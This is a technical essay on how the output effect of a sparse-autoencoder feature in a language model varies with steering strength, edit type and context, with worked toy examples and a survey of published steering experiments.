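# How a Feature's Effect on Model Output Depends on Steering Strength and Context

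## What a feature is, and what it means to measure its output effect

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Much recent work on language models breaks those numbers into units called features and attaches a short description to each. Some descriptions cover the text that activates a feature, while others cover the feature's effect on the text the model writes. The second kind is harder to get right because the effect depends on how strongly a researcher changes the feature, in which sentence, and whether the change turns the feature up or removes it.

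### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token from this distribution and adding it to the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position, and each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of simple units) process each position separately.

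The model's vector at a token depends only on the token's context, meaning the text up to and including that token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences that begin "The bar", one about closing time and one about metal. The model has the same vector at "bar" in both, because the words that show whether it means a pub or a rod come later.

After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

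### Sparse autoencoders and their features

Single coordinates of the residual stream seldom mean anything to a person. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates, giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to recover such directions. Write h for the residual stream vector at one position. The encoder half of the SAE computes an activation value for every feature i in its dictionary:

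zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder half then rebuilds the vector from the features that came out above zero:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed vector, the feature's decoder direction. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the activation values. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

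The reconstruction depends only on the product of z and d, so doubling the length of d and halving every value of z would leave the feature the same. Templeton and colleagues remove this ambiguity by scaling every direction to length one and multiplying the activation value by the old length. From here on, z and d without an index refer to the feature under study.

A feature has an encoder vector w, which determines which activations make it fire, and a separate decoder direction d, which is what the feature contributes once it has fired. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. A feature can therefore have both an input label, which describes the text that activates it, and an output label, which describes its effect on the model's output.

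Templeton and colleagues test what a feature responds to separately from how it affects output. One of their features fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid arguments, but not on typos in English prose. This supports the input label "errors in code" but is not evidence about the feature's effect on output. They note that a feature could in principle respond to something consistently and have no function at all. To test the output effect, they set the feature to three times its largest recorded value, which the model does not reach by itself, on a prompt with correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model printed the result that the program would have given without the bug.

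### Three ways to edit a feature

Experiments of this sort change the activation in the middle of a forward pass, which is one run of the model from text to logits, and let the remaining layers work on the changed vector. Three edits are common. Writing h′ for the new vector:

- Additive steering: h′ = h + αd
- Clamping to a value c: h′ = h + (c − z)d
- Ablation: h′ = h − zd

Additive steering adds the same vector everywhere, regardless of the feature's current value. Clamping sets the feature's value to c. Ablation is clamping with c = 0, so it changes nothing in contexts where the feature is already inactive.

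The SAE never reconstructs h perfectly, so it leaves a reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. To clamp a feature, a researcher encodes h, replaces the feature's value z with c while leaving every other feature's value unchanged, decodes, and adds e back. Because the decoder is a weighted sum plus a bias, the bias and the other features' terms cancel, and clamping changes h by (c − z)d.

If the researcher left e out, the experiment would change two things at once. With an SAE that accounts for 65% of the variance, swapping h for its reconstruction throws away up to 35% of it, and the output may move a good deal before anyone has touched the feature. There are two remedies. Templeton and colleagues, like Jørgensen and Hansen, put the error back unchanged. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead use the reconstruction in both runs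 when they study single features: one run gets ĥ, the other gets ĥ − zd, and the error is missing from both. (They go back to the first remedy when they ablate whole groups of features to see whether the model still solves a task.)

In both designs, the two runs differ by exactly zd at the site of the edit. But the later layers receive vectors near h in one design and near h − e in the other. Because those layers are nonlinear, the measured effect of the same feature in the same sentence can differ somewhat between the designs.

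### The sign problem of clamping

Clamping a feature to a fixed value can amplify it in one context and suppress it in another. For example, clamping a feature to 3 adds d where its value is 2, which amplifies it, and subtracts 2d where its value is 5, which suppresses it.

This can make an average misleading even when the feature's effect is consistent. Suppose the feature raises a token's logit by 0.5 per unit of strength, at every strength and in every context. Clamping to 3 then changes the logit by +0.5 in the first context and by −1 in the second, for a mean of −0.25. Anyone who thinks of clamping as switching the feature on would wrongly conclude that the feature lowers the logit.

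For this reason, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses only additive steering, to avoid "clamp-style sign flips". A clamp that acts only where z is below c would also avoid them. Setting c above every value that the feature takes naturally would too, but it would push the model into activations that ordinary text does not produce.

The problem can also occur within a single prompt. Duan edits only the last token position. Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature at every position, as do Jørgensen and Hansen, who include the start-of-sequence token. Suppose the feature has the value 5 at one token of a ten-token prompt and 0 at the other nine. Clamping it to 3 at every position lowers it at the one token where it was active and raises it at the nine where it was inactive.

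Steering strength needs the same care, because papers state it in different units. Duan uses an α of 1.0, a raw multiple of the decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the feature's largest value on the SAE's training data, and mostly try values between −10 and 10. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw values from 100 to 575. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods of steering models, defines α as a steering factor times the feature's maximal activation. The same number can mean a much weaker edit in one paper than in another, so two reports that a feature "does X when steered" may describe very different edits.

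### What counts as the output effect

With the edit pinned down, the output effect is a difference between two runs:

effect = φ(h′) − φ(h)

The function φ represents the rest of the model plus a readout, which is the number or list of numbers the researcher takes from the output. The effect therefore depends on the feature, the type of edit, the strength, the context (the text and the position at which the researcher edits and measures) and the readout. A description of the measurement needs to specify all five.

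Duan subtracts the clean logits from the steered logits for every token. Hoang and colleagues subtract the baseline logits from the ablated logits, so a positive difference means that removing the feature raised a token's logit and the feature had been suppressing that token. The feature's contribution is this difference with its sign flipped.

Probabilities are easy to understand, but using them to measure a feature's effect adds some context dependence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) relates changes in a model's hidden state to changes in its output probabilities and notes that the relation depends on the model's initial probabilities. For example, raising one token's logit by 1, with the others fixed, moves its probability from 50% to about 73%, or from 99% to about 99.6%. The same logit effect produces probability changes that differ by a factor of almost forty, so a researcher who reports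 probabilities will see the feature as strong in one context and very weak in the other.

Once a steered model writes a different first word, the rest of its text depends on that word as well as on the edit. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) isolates the edit's effect on later tokens by teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the original continuation regardless of what it would have written. Wu and colleagues instead let the steered model write up to 128 tokens freely, and another language model then scores the text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. This score is closer to what a user would notice, but it combines the feature's immediate effect with the model's later responses to its own words.

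### The small-step approximation

For very small edits there is a simple formula for the effect, and it shows where the trouble with output labels comes from. Fix a context, and let ℓ(h) be the logits as a function of the vector at the edited position, with the rest of the text unchanged. If ℓ is smooth near h, a Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(h + αd) = ℓ(h) + αJ(h)d + terms of order α²

J(h) is the Jacobian of the logits at h. It is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per coordinate of h, and each entry gives the rate at which one logit rises as one coordinate rises. Call it the context's own sensitivity matrix. Drop the last terms and the effect of additive steering is

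effect ≈ αJ(h)d

The product J(h)d contains one number per token, the rate at which that token's logit changes per unit of strength α. For clamping, α becomes c − z, and for ablation it becomes −z. If the researcher edits several positions, their contributions add up. Each contribution has its own sensitivity matrix and, with clamping, its own sign.

This approximation doesn't require writing out the whole matrix, because automatic differentiation can compute the product with d directly, as *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* does for arbitrary directions. The approximation is good enough to be useful. Templeton and colleagues tested a form of it called attribution, which multiplies a feature's value by a gradient along its direction. On two prompts, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effects of real ablations, compared with 0.12 for activation values alone. How strongly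 a feature fires is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. Even with a correlation of 0.81, the approximation can fail badly for individual features.

How small a step has to be must be found by experiment. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested 46 Jacobians of single transformer layers and found an error of around 5% for perturbations below 0.1 on the paper's scale. An edit in the middle of a model passes through many layers before it reaches the logits, and the error may not stay at 5% across them. Researchers also usually steer with strengths that are far from small.

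### Why the same direction has different effects

In the formula, the researcher chooses α and the SAE fixes d. The third part, J(h), changes from one context to the next even though the model's weights do not, because the later layers are not linear. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) gives the simplest case, a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix M and then applies a function σ to every unit. Its Jacobian is M with each row multiplied by the slope of σ at the corresponding unit's current input. If σ is ReLU, the slope is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off, so the preceding text determines which units pass the edit along and which block it.

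The parts of a transformer do this in different ways. MLP layers behave much like the simple layer. Attention layers compute weights over earlier positions by comparing vectors, so adding d can change where a position attends, by an amount that depends on the rest of the text. An edit at an earlier position may not reach the last one if no later attention layer attends to the edited position. Normalisation divides the vector by its length (up to a constant), so the same αd has half the weight when added to a vector twice as long. Normalisation also cancels the part of αd that points along the existing vector.

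The residual stream carries part of αd unchanged from the edited layer to the output. If that were the only route, and normalisation multiplied by a constant, the effect on the logits would be proportional to αWd, where W is the unembedding matrix. The feature would then promote the same tokens in every context, and a label could list them. Researchers do make such lists. Wu and colleagues, for example, print the top tokens for some of their steering directions this way. The effect varies with context because of what this calculation leaves out, namely the later layers and the variation in normalisation.

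Hoang and colleagues make the same point in terms of ablation. Removing a feature changes the reconstruction by −zd, which varies across contexts only in length, not direction. The effect is measured after further attention layers, MLP layers and normalisation, which may not preserve that direction.

As a compromise, the Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026) replaces all later layers with one Jacobian averaged over token positions and many prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that the averaging separates a model's general disposition to produce a token from what it would do in a particular context. Applied to a decoder direction, the lens gives a single list of tokens that looks much like an output label. How well the list describes any one context depends on how far that context's J(h) is from the average.

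### What one output label commits a researcher to

Someone who gives a feature a single output label, such as "makes the model talk about bridges", is making three claims about the effect defined above.

1. It is of the same kind at every strength. More steering may produce more talk of bridges, but it should not produce something else.
2. It is of the same kind in every context, at least in every context where the label is supposed to apply.
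3. Ablation has the opposite effect. Where the feature is active, taking it out should make talk of bridges less likely.

In terms of logits, there should be one direction u such that amplifying the feature moves the logits along u by some positive amount in every context and at every strength, and ablating it moves them along −u. The amounts can vary. If the later layers were linear, J would be the same matrix everywhere, u would be Jd, and all three claims would hold. In real models the later layers are nonlinear, so each claim can fail independently of the others.

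Duan judges whether a feature has the same kind of effect across contexts by comparing the directions of its logit effects. He computes the mean logit effect over all contexts, then averages the cosine similarity between that mean and the effect in each context. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of logit changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. He reports a signed average and one that ignores the sign of each similarity, and uses the unsigned one as the main measure of stability when he selects features. That may be sensible for steering research, but it is too lenient for labels. If a feature changes only the logit of "yes", raising it in two thirds of contexts and lowering it by the same amount in the rest, its unsigned score is a perfect 1. Its signed score is one third, and the label "promotes yes" would not be true of it.

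Requiring one fixed list of tokens is too strict for some features. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a random word pattern and repeat the word that followed it. A feature that helps with this would raise a different token in every prompt, but "promotes the word that came next last time" could still be a good label. So "the same kind" can refer to the same tokens or to the same rule for choosing tokens. The second reading accepts more features but is much harder to check, because the researcher needs to know what the rule predicts in each context.

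In the small-step formula, reversing the sign of α reverses the sign of αJ(h)d, but the formula holds only for tiny steps from z. Ablation goes all the way from z to zero, and the sensitivity matrix may change several times over that distance, so the third claim does not follow from the formula.

### A worked example

A toy model with a single output score is enough to break all three claims. The numbers are invented. Let z be the feature's activation value, let s be a number that sums up what the rest of the context contributes, and let the score be

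y = ReLU(z + s − 1) − 2·ReLU(z + s − 4)

This network has two units that both take the sum z + s as input. The first switches on when the sum passes 1 and pushes the score y up. The second switches on when the sum passes 4 and pushes y down twice as hard. So y stays at 0 until the sum reaches 1, rises with slope +1 to a peak of 3 at a sum of 4, and then falls with slope −1. That slope is the toy version of J(h)d. The feature always adds to the sum, so its direction is fixed, like a decoder direction.

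For example, the feature can have the same value, z = 2, in two contexts. In the first, the rest of the context contributes nothing (s = 0), so the sum is 2 and y = 1. In the second, the rest of the context contributes s = 3, so the sum is 5 and y = 2.

| Context | Edit | Sum after the edit | y after the edit | Change in y | Small-step prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | ablation | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
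| s = 0 | add 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| s = 0 | add 6 | 8 | −1 | −2 | +6 |
| s = 3 | ablation | 3 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| s = 3 | add 1 | 6 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first context, ablation and a small addition both indicate that the feature raises y. Adding 6 lowers y instead, because the edit pushes the sum far past the peak. A researcher who ran only the first two experiments would miss this. Adding 2 gives the largest gain, +2. The gain falls back to zero when the researcher adds 4, and adding more than that lowers y.

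In the second context, the sum is already past the peak, so adding 1 to the feature lowers y, though the same edit to the same feature value raised y in the first context. Ablating the feature moves the sum from 5 back to 3. Along the way, y rises from 2 to 3 and then falls back to 2, so ablation has no net effect. A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that the feature is irrelevant here, even though it is active and small changes to it affect y.

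The small-step prediction is exact for the additions of 1 and wrong in every other case, including both ablations. Averaging the slopes in the two contexts does not help, because they are +1 and −1. Their mean of 0 would imply that small changes to the feature do not affect y, which is false in both contexts.

This example doesn't depend on noise, an imperfect SAE or a badly chosen feature. The input label fits both contexts, and z is 2 in both, so someone who looked only at activations would have no reason to suspect that the two cases differ.

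## How the effect changes with steering strength

In the worked example above, stronger steering reversed the feature's effect because a second unit switched on and pushed the score back down. Probabilities can reverse even without such a unit, because softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 100%. A token can therefore lose probability while its logit is still rising. Most published curves of effect against strength plot probabilities or judgements of generated text, so a bend in such a curve does not by itself mean that the feature has started to do something else.

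### Three tokens whose logits move in straight lines

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and additive steering at strength α gives them the logits A = −4 + 2α, B = α and C = 2. The probabilities are then:

| α | A | B | C | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 1.88 |

As steering strength increases, B's probability rises from 12% to 58%, then falls back to 12%, by which point A's is 88%. B's logit rises by exactly 1 per unit of strength throughout. Its probability falls only because A's logit rises twice as fast.

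The last column explains the timing. Call the amount by which a token's logit rises per unit of α its slope, and let the average slope weight each token by its current probability. Differentiating the softmax function gives

rate of change of a token's probability = its probability × (its slope − the average slope)

As the steering strength α increases, probability shifts towards tokens with larger slopes, so the average slope rises. B has a slope of 1, so its probability rises until the average slope reaches 1, at α = 3, and then falls. A's probability always rises because it has the largest slope, and C's always falls because it has the smallest.

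Text sampled from this model will mostly show B at α = 3 and mostly show A at α = 6. Researchers who sampled at different strengths would therefore write different output labels for the same feature, although its effect on the logits is the same at every strength. A feature can thus have one kind of effect on logits at all strengths while its effect on generated text changes in kind.

### The single-peak theorem

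Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They steer with a dense difference-of-means vector, which is a model's average activation on texts that express a concept minus its average on texts that do not. They leave steering with single entries from an SAE's dictionary to future work.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model that gives every context its own vector h, which training can set to anything, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. The model has no layers after the edit and no normalisation, so each logit changes linearly with steering strength. In the training data, the vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping concepts of equal size, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a_z, and all other contexts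 with a smaller probability b_z. The researchers also assume that the model has learned these probabilities exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

The quantity that decides what happens to a token is its log-odds, M(z). This is the average log-probability of z over the contexts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability over the contrasting contexts. In a perfectly trained model, the logits are log-probabilities plus a constant for each context. M(z) is therefore the slope of z's logit under steering, up to a constant that all tokens share and that softmax cancels. The steered probability is proportional to

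p(z | context) · e^(αM(z))

In the example above, the log-odds of A, B and C would be 2, 1 and 0. According to the theorem, each token's probability rises up to a certain steering strength and then falls, except for tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds. As strength increases, the probability of those with the highest always rises, and the probability of those with the lowest always falls. Some tokens peak at a negative α, so any positive steering lowers their probability.

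Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it because their M(z) is lower. For a token in the target concept, all of the positive contexts and none of the negative ones belong to its concept, so M(z) = log(a_z / b_z), which is above zero. For any other token, the positive contexts give the lower probability b_z and the negative contexts give b_z or a_z, so M(z) is zero or less. As α grows, the average slope passes these lower values first.

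Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the average probability of the target concept's tokens always rises with steering strength α, along an S-shaped curve, even though the probabilities of most of those tokens individually rise and then fall. In their model, the label "promotes words about joy" could be true at every strength, while "promotes the word happy" would be true only up to a certain strength.

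The position of the peak depends on the context, because the average slope depends on the tokens' starting probabilities. If the three tokens keep the same slopes but the context gives A a starting logit of 0 instead of −4, B peaks at α = 1 instead of 3. Raising α from 1 to 3 changes the logits by the same amounts in both contexts, but it raises B's probability from 27% to 58% in the original context and lowers it from 16% to 5% in the new one.

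The theory also predicts that, for small α, steering raises the model's average loss on its training data in proportion to α². The coefficient is half the variance of the log-odds, averaged over contexts. Doubling a weak edit therefore doubles its effect on the logits but quadruples the extra loss. This is one reason to expect a middle range of strengths where steering changes the output but the text is still good.

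### What happens at very large strengths

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also have a result for real transformers, with attention, MLP layers and normalisation. If a researcher adds αv at every token position, the residual stream carries it to the end of the model. Each later layer normalises its input before using it, so whatever the layer adds stays bounded however large α becomes. When α is large, the final normalisation therefore receives a vector that is almost entirely αv and divides it by its length. As α grows, the logits approach W times the normalised v, and for large negative α they approach W times the normalised −v.

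At a high enough steering strength, the model gives the same distribution over next tokens whatever the prompt. This result doesn't depend on the steering vector v being a difference of means, so it also applies to an SAE's decoder direction.

Researchers also multiply a decoder direction by W to make the lists of promoted tokens described earlier. These lists rank tokens correctly at extreme strength, when the model has stopped responding to its input. At very small strengths, the effect is αJ(h)d, so a feature can promote one set of tokens at small strengths and another at huge ones. Huge strengths also put the model in states that ordinary text never produces.

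### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They built dense vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, and mostly steered a middle layer.

They plotted next-token probabilities for a fixed prompt, using the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theorem predicts. But choosing tokens by their probability at high strength favours the ones that steering promotes, so the plots give little evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the most extreme log-odds should be the most likely at large α. That held when they steered the final layer, but not in general at intermediate layers. The simplified model has no layers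 after the edit, so it should fit best at the final layer.

They also measured how often a concept showed up in generated text. For each strength they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and used another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped, although they describe this prediction in the appendix as only "partially verified (more often true than false)". In some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. When they steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil, and a stricter prompt for the judge removed most of it.

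The third check measured loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss formed a U-shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths, as the limit predicts.

### Curves for single SAE features

Most experiments with single SAE features measure the effect in generated text or sampled answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) is an early example, on a model that is now several generations old. It steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, with steering factors from −20 to 20. The researchers sampled ten answers to each multiple-choice question. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, so the researchers measured bias only inside it.

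Even at strengths that leave a model's general abilities intact, steering a feature can have effects that the feature's name does not suggest. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration raised them by 3.9%.

Later work has not kept the idea of one safe range for every feature. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had to choose the strength separately for each concept. They steered two of Google's Gemma 2 models at two layers each, tried 14 steering factors per concept, picked the best factor on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Raising the factor lowered the score for following the instruction with every method, whether the direction was a single SAE feature or a dense vector. The score for containing the concept rose and then fell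 at the earlier layers, but rose more or less throughout at the later layers.

This difference fits the earlier point that the layers after an edit make its effect on the logits nonlinear, since an edit near the end of the model passes through fewer layers.

Wu and colleagues combine the scores for concept, instruction and fluency with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Single SAE features averaged 0.165 out of 2 at the strength chosen for each concept, and difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. For many features, no strength produced the concept and kept the answer relevant and fluent. In one example, they asked the model to explain natural selection while steering with a feature labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At a factor of 4, the model wrote that natural selection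 "was a resounding success" and credited the energy and enthusiasm of everyone involved. The judge gave 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The label "reports on a successful event" would fit this output at least as well as the feature's own label.

They also compared addition with clamping, using clamp values from 0.4 to 100 times the feature's largest activation. Clamping did worse, averaging 0.088. Clamping only where the feature was below the target value scored 0.090, so the sign problem described earlier does not explain the gap. More surprisingly, small clamps, like large ones, raised the concept score and lowered the instruction score.

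Wu and colleagues call this trend odd and do not explain it. One possible cause is their clamping formula, which computes the feature's current value as w · h, with no bias and no cut-off at zero. If their code does the same, an inactive feature could get a large value instead of zero. A small clamp would then subtract a large multiple of d, which is strong steering in the negative direction. But the formula may only be shorthand, and this guess would not explain why the concept score goes up at both ends. Until the cause is known, a response to a small clamp in this benchmark is weak evidence about a feature's effect at small strengths.

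### A peak that belongs to the model's recovery

Sometimes the peak is in something other than the feature's effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while adding the decoder direction of an unrelated SAE feature to every generated token. In one case, they asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on probability.

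One experiment tested ten steering strengths around a threshold, defined as the boost at which a judge model gives first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. Restarts and successful restarts were both most common a little below the threshold, at 2.7% and 1.0% of responses. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering reduced the text to repetition. The exact position of the peak is uncertain, however, because each level had only about 226 responses, so 1.0% is two or three responses. It is much better established that restarts happen at all, since in a larger experiment with the strength calibrated for each feature, 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses contained a restart, compared with none of 7,892 unsteered ones.

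The gap between 2.7% and 7.4% comes partly from the units used to measure steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the same boost is too strong for some features and too weak for others.

In a further control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening as if it had written it, and the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. The restarts are therefore largely a response to the off-topic text already written, and the feature affects them only indirectly. An output label for the body-positions feature should probably not mention apologies, even though a researcher who read only the text generated at that strength would see them.

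The SAE for the 70B model was trained on layer 50, but the researchers added its directions at layer 33 because that gave better results, so the directions were not features of the layer being steered. Dense vectors built from Wikipedia text produced a similar rate of successful restarts, 3.6% compared with 3.8% for the SAE directions.

### Three shapes in one model

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many parallel sub-networks. For each of five traits, such as autonomy and eagerness to use tools, Yap trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of SAE feature values that predicts the trait) and used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a single steering direction. Each direction mixes many features. Half of the vector's squared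 length comes from the 48 largest features for autonomy and the 113 largest for tool use.

The readout is behaviour. The model works through 50 tasks in which it can search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user a question, and Yap counts the calls. For two of the traits, with the vector added at all positions, the counts were:

| Strength | Autonomy: calls other than questions | Autonomy: tasks with no calls | Tool use: calls other than questions | Tool use: tasks with no calls |
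|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Yap sorts the five traits into three groups by how the effect of steering changes with strength. For autonomy and deference, the effect rises to a peak and then collapses. The vectors for persistence and risk only suppress behavior, making the model ask fewer questions without doing anything else instead. Tool use shows what Yap calls a phase transition. Medium strengths make the model worse, and a high strength moves it into a new mode in which 88% of its tool calls are web searches.

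The evidence for the phase transition depends on the measure. As steering strength increases, the share of tasks with no calls gets worse and then improves, but the average number of calls rises with each increase. Three strengths are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep curve.

Yap's autonomy score has a similar weakness, because it is 1 for any task in which the model asks the user nothing. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector gets a perfect score even though the model makes no calls of any kind. At a strength of 2, the persistence and risk vectors score higher on autonomy than the autonomy vector does, for the same reason. A curve of this score would rise and level off at its maximum without showing the collapse.

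The size of the edit does not predict the collapse. Yap reports that the tool-use vector at strength 3 is 12.8 times the typical size of the residual stream, and the model still made tool calls in 74% of tasks. The deference vector at strength 3 is smaller, at 10.2 times that size, but the model made no tool calls. The vectors act at different layers, which may explain some of the difference.

### Evidence for straight lines

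Some responses to steering are close to linear. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built dense difference-of-means vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five "moral foundations" of a psychological theory. They added each vector at the last token position in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, and had the models answer a standard questionnaire. They measured the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities.

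In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the ratings (R² ≥ 0.90). Positive steering strengthened the foundation and negative steering weakened it. An output label depends on this relationship between strength and effect, which held across four model families.

They repeated the experiment in four models, steering with the sum of the ten SAE decoder directions closest to each dense vector. The sum moved the ratings more steeply than the dense vector in 17 of 20 cases. This is evidence that SAE features can steer predictably as a group, but it does not show that any of the ten does so alone.

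Even where responses are linear, the slopes differ a great deal. For Mistral-7B, the slope was 0.13 in the base model and 2.62 in the version trained to follow instructions, so the same kind of vector had an effect about twenty times as strong.

The linear fits are weaker evidence of a linear effect than they look. Yu and colleagues chose the layer to steer by how good its response curve was, so their figures may not hold for other layers. An R² of 0.90 also doesn't rule out the S-shaped curve that the theory above predicts for the probability of a concept. A straight line fitted to the S-curve tanh(x) at evenly spaced points from −2 to 2 has an R² of about 0.97, even though the curve covers 96% of its range over that interval. From −3 to 3, R² is still about 0.93. Ratings on a bounded scale have to level off somewhere, so an S-curve is the more natural reading of the same data, and it differs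 from a straight line only at the ends.

### What separates the linear cases from the others

| Source | Direction | Readout | Response to strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | dense vector | next-token probabilities | most plotted tokens peak once |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | dense vector | judged text | mostly S-shaped |
| Anthropic | single SAE feature | sampled multiple-choice answers | accuracy holds from −5 to 5, then drops |
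| Wu and colleagues | single SAE feature or dense vector | judged text | concept score rises then falls, or keeps rising, by layer |
| McKenzie and colleagues | single SAE feature | judged text | restarts peak just below the threshold |
| Yap | mixture of many SAE features | counts of tool calls | three shapes |
| Yu and colleagues | dense vector | expected ratings from logits | close to linear |

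The type of direction does not seem to separate the two groups. Dense vectors appear in both, and in AxBench, instruction following declined in the same way for dense vectors and single features.

The way each study measures the effect explains more of the difference. Yu and colleagues read one answer from the model's probabilities, so their measurement doesn't depend on text the model has already written under steering. Their expected rating also averages over the possible answers, which smooths out competition between individual tokens. Yap's tasks require a correctly formatted call, so the count drops to zero as soon as the model can't produce one.

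Sampling can make a steady change look like a jump. In the three-token example, A's logit rises steadily from the start, but A's probability is still only 1.3% at α = 1. A researcher who drew 32 samples there would not see A in any of them about two times in three. At α = 3, the same researcher would see it about seven times. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that in real models, a concept's tokens can gain probability over a range of steering strengths before they appear in generated text.

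The apparent shape of the curve also depends on the range of strengths tested, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Yu and colleagues report that their models kept their general abilities for edits of up to 0.20 in either direction, on a scale relative to the size of the activations. The collapses in AxBench and in Yap's experiments come from increasing the strength until the output breaks. Because each study has its own units, nobody can yet plot all these curves on one axis and check whether the linear ones are the low-strength part of the others.

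None of these curves shows how steering a single SAE feature changes the logits, the measurement most relevant to an output label. With little compute, a researcher could take one feature and one fixed prompt, record the change in every logit at many strengths, and compute the cosine similarity between the changes at weak and strong settings, as Duan does between contexts. If the similarity stays near 1, the feature pushes the logits in the same direction throughout, and any rise and fall in probabilities comes from softmax. If it drops, the later layers or the final normalisation have changed the effect itself, and the label needs to include the strengths at which it applies.

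## What happens when a feature is pushed beyond the values the model produces

Strong steering probably makes a model's output collapse partly because large edits put the model into internal states that ordinary text never produces. An effect that appears only in such a state may be poor evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

### Natural values and natural combinations

A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary inputs. The encoder's ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the range starts at zero and every negative clamp lies outside it. The upper end is an estimate, because researchers record the largest value on a sample of text. The sample that Templeton and colleagues used contained no chat transcripts or images, although Claude 3 Sonnet processes both, so a feature could exceed its recorded maximum without any steering.

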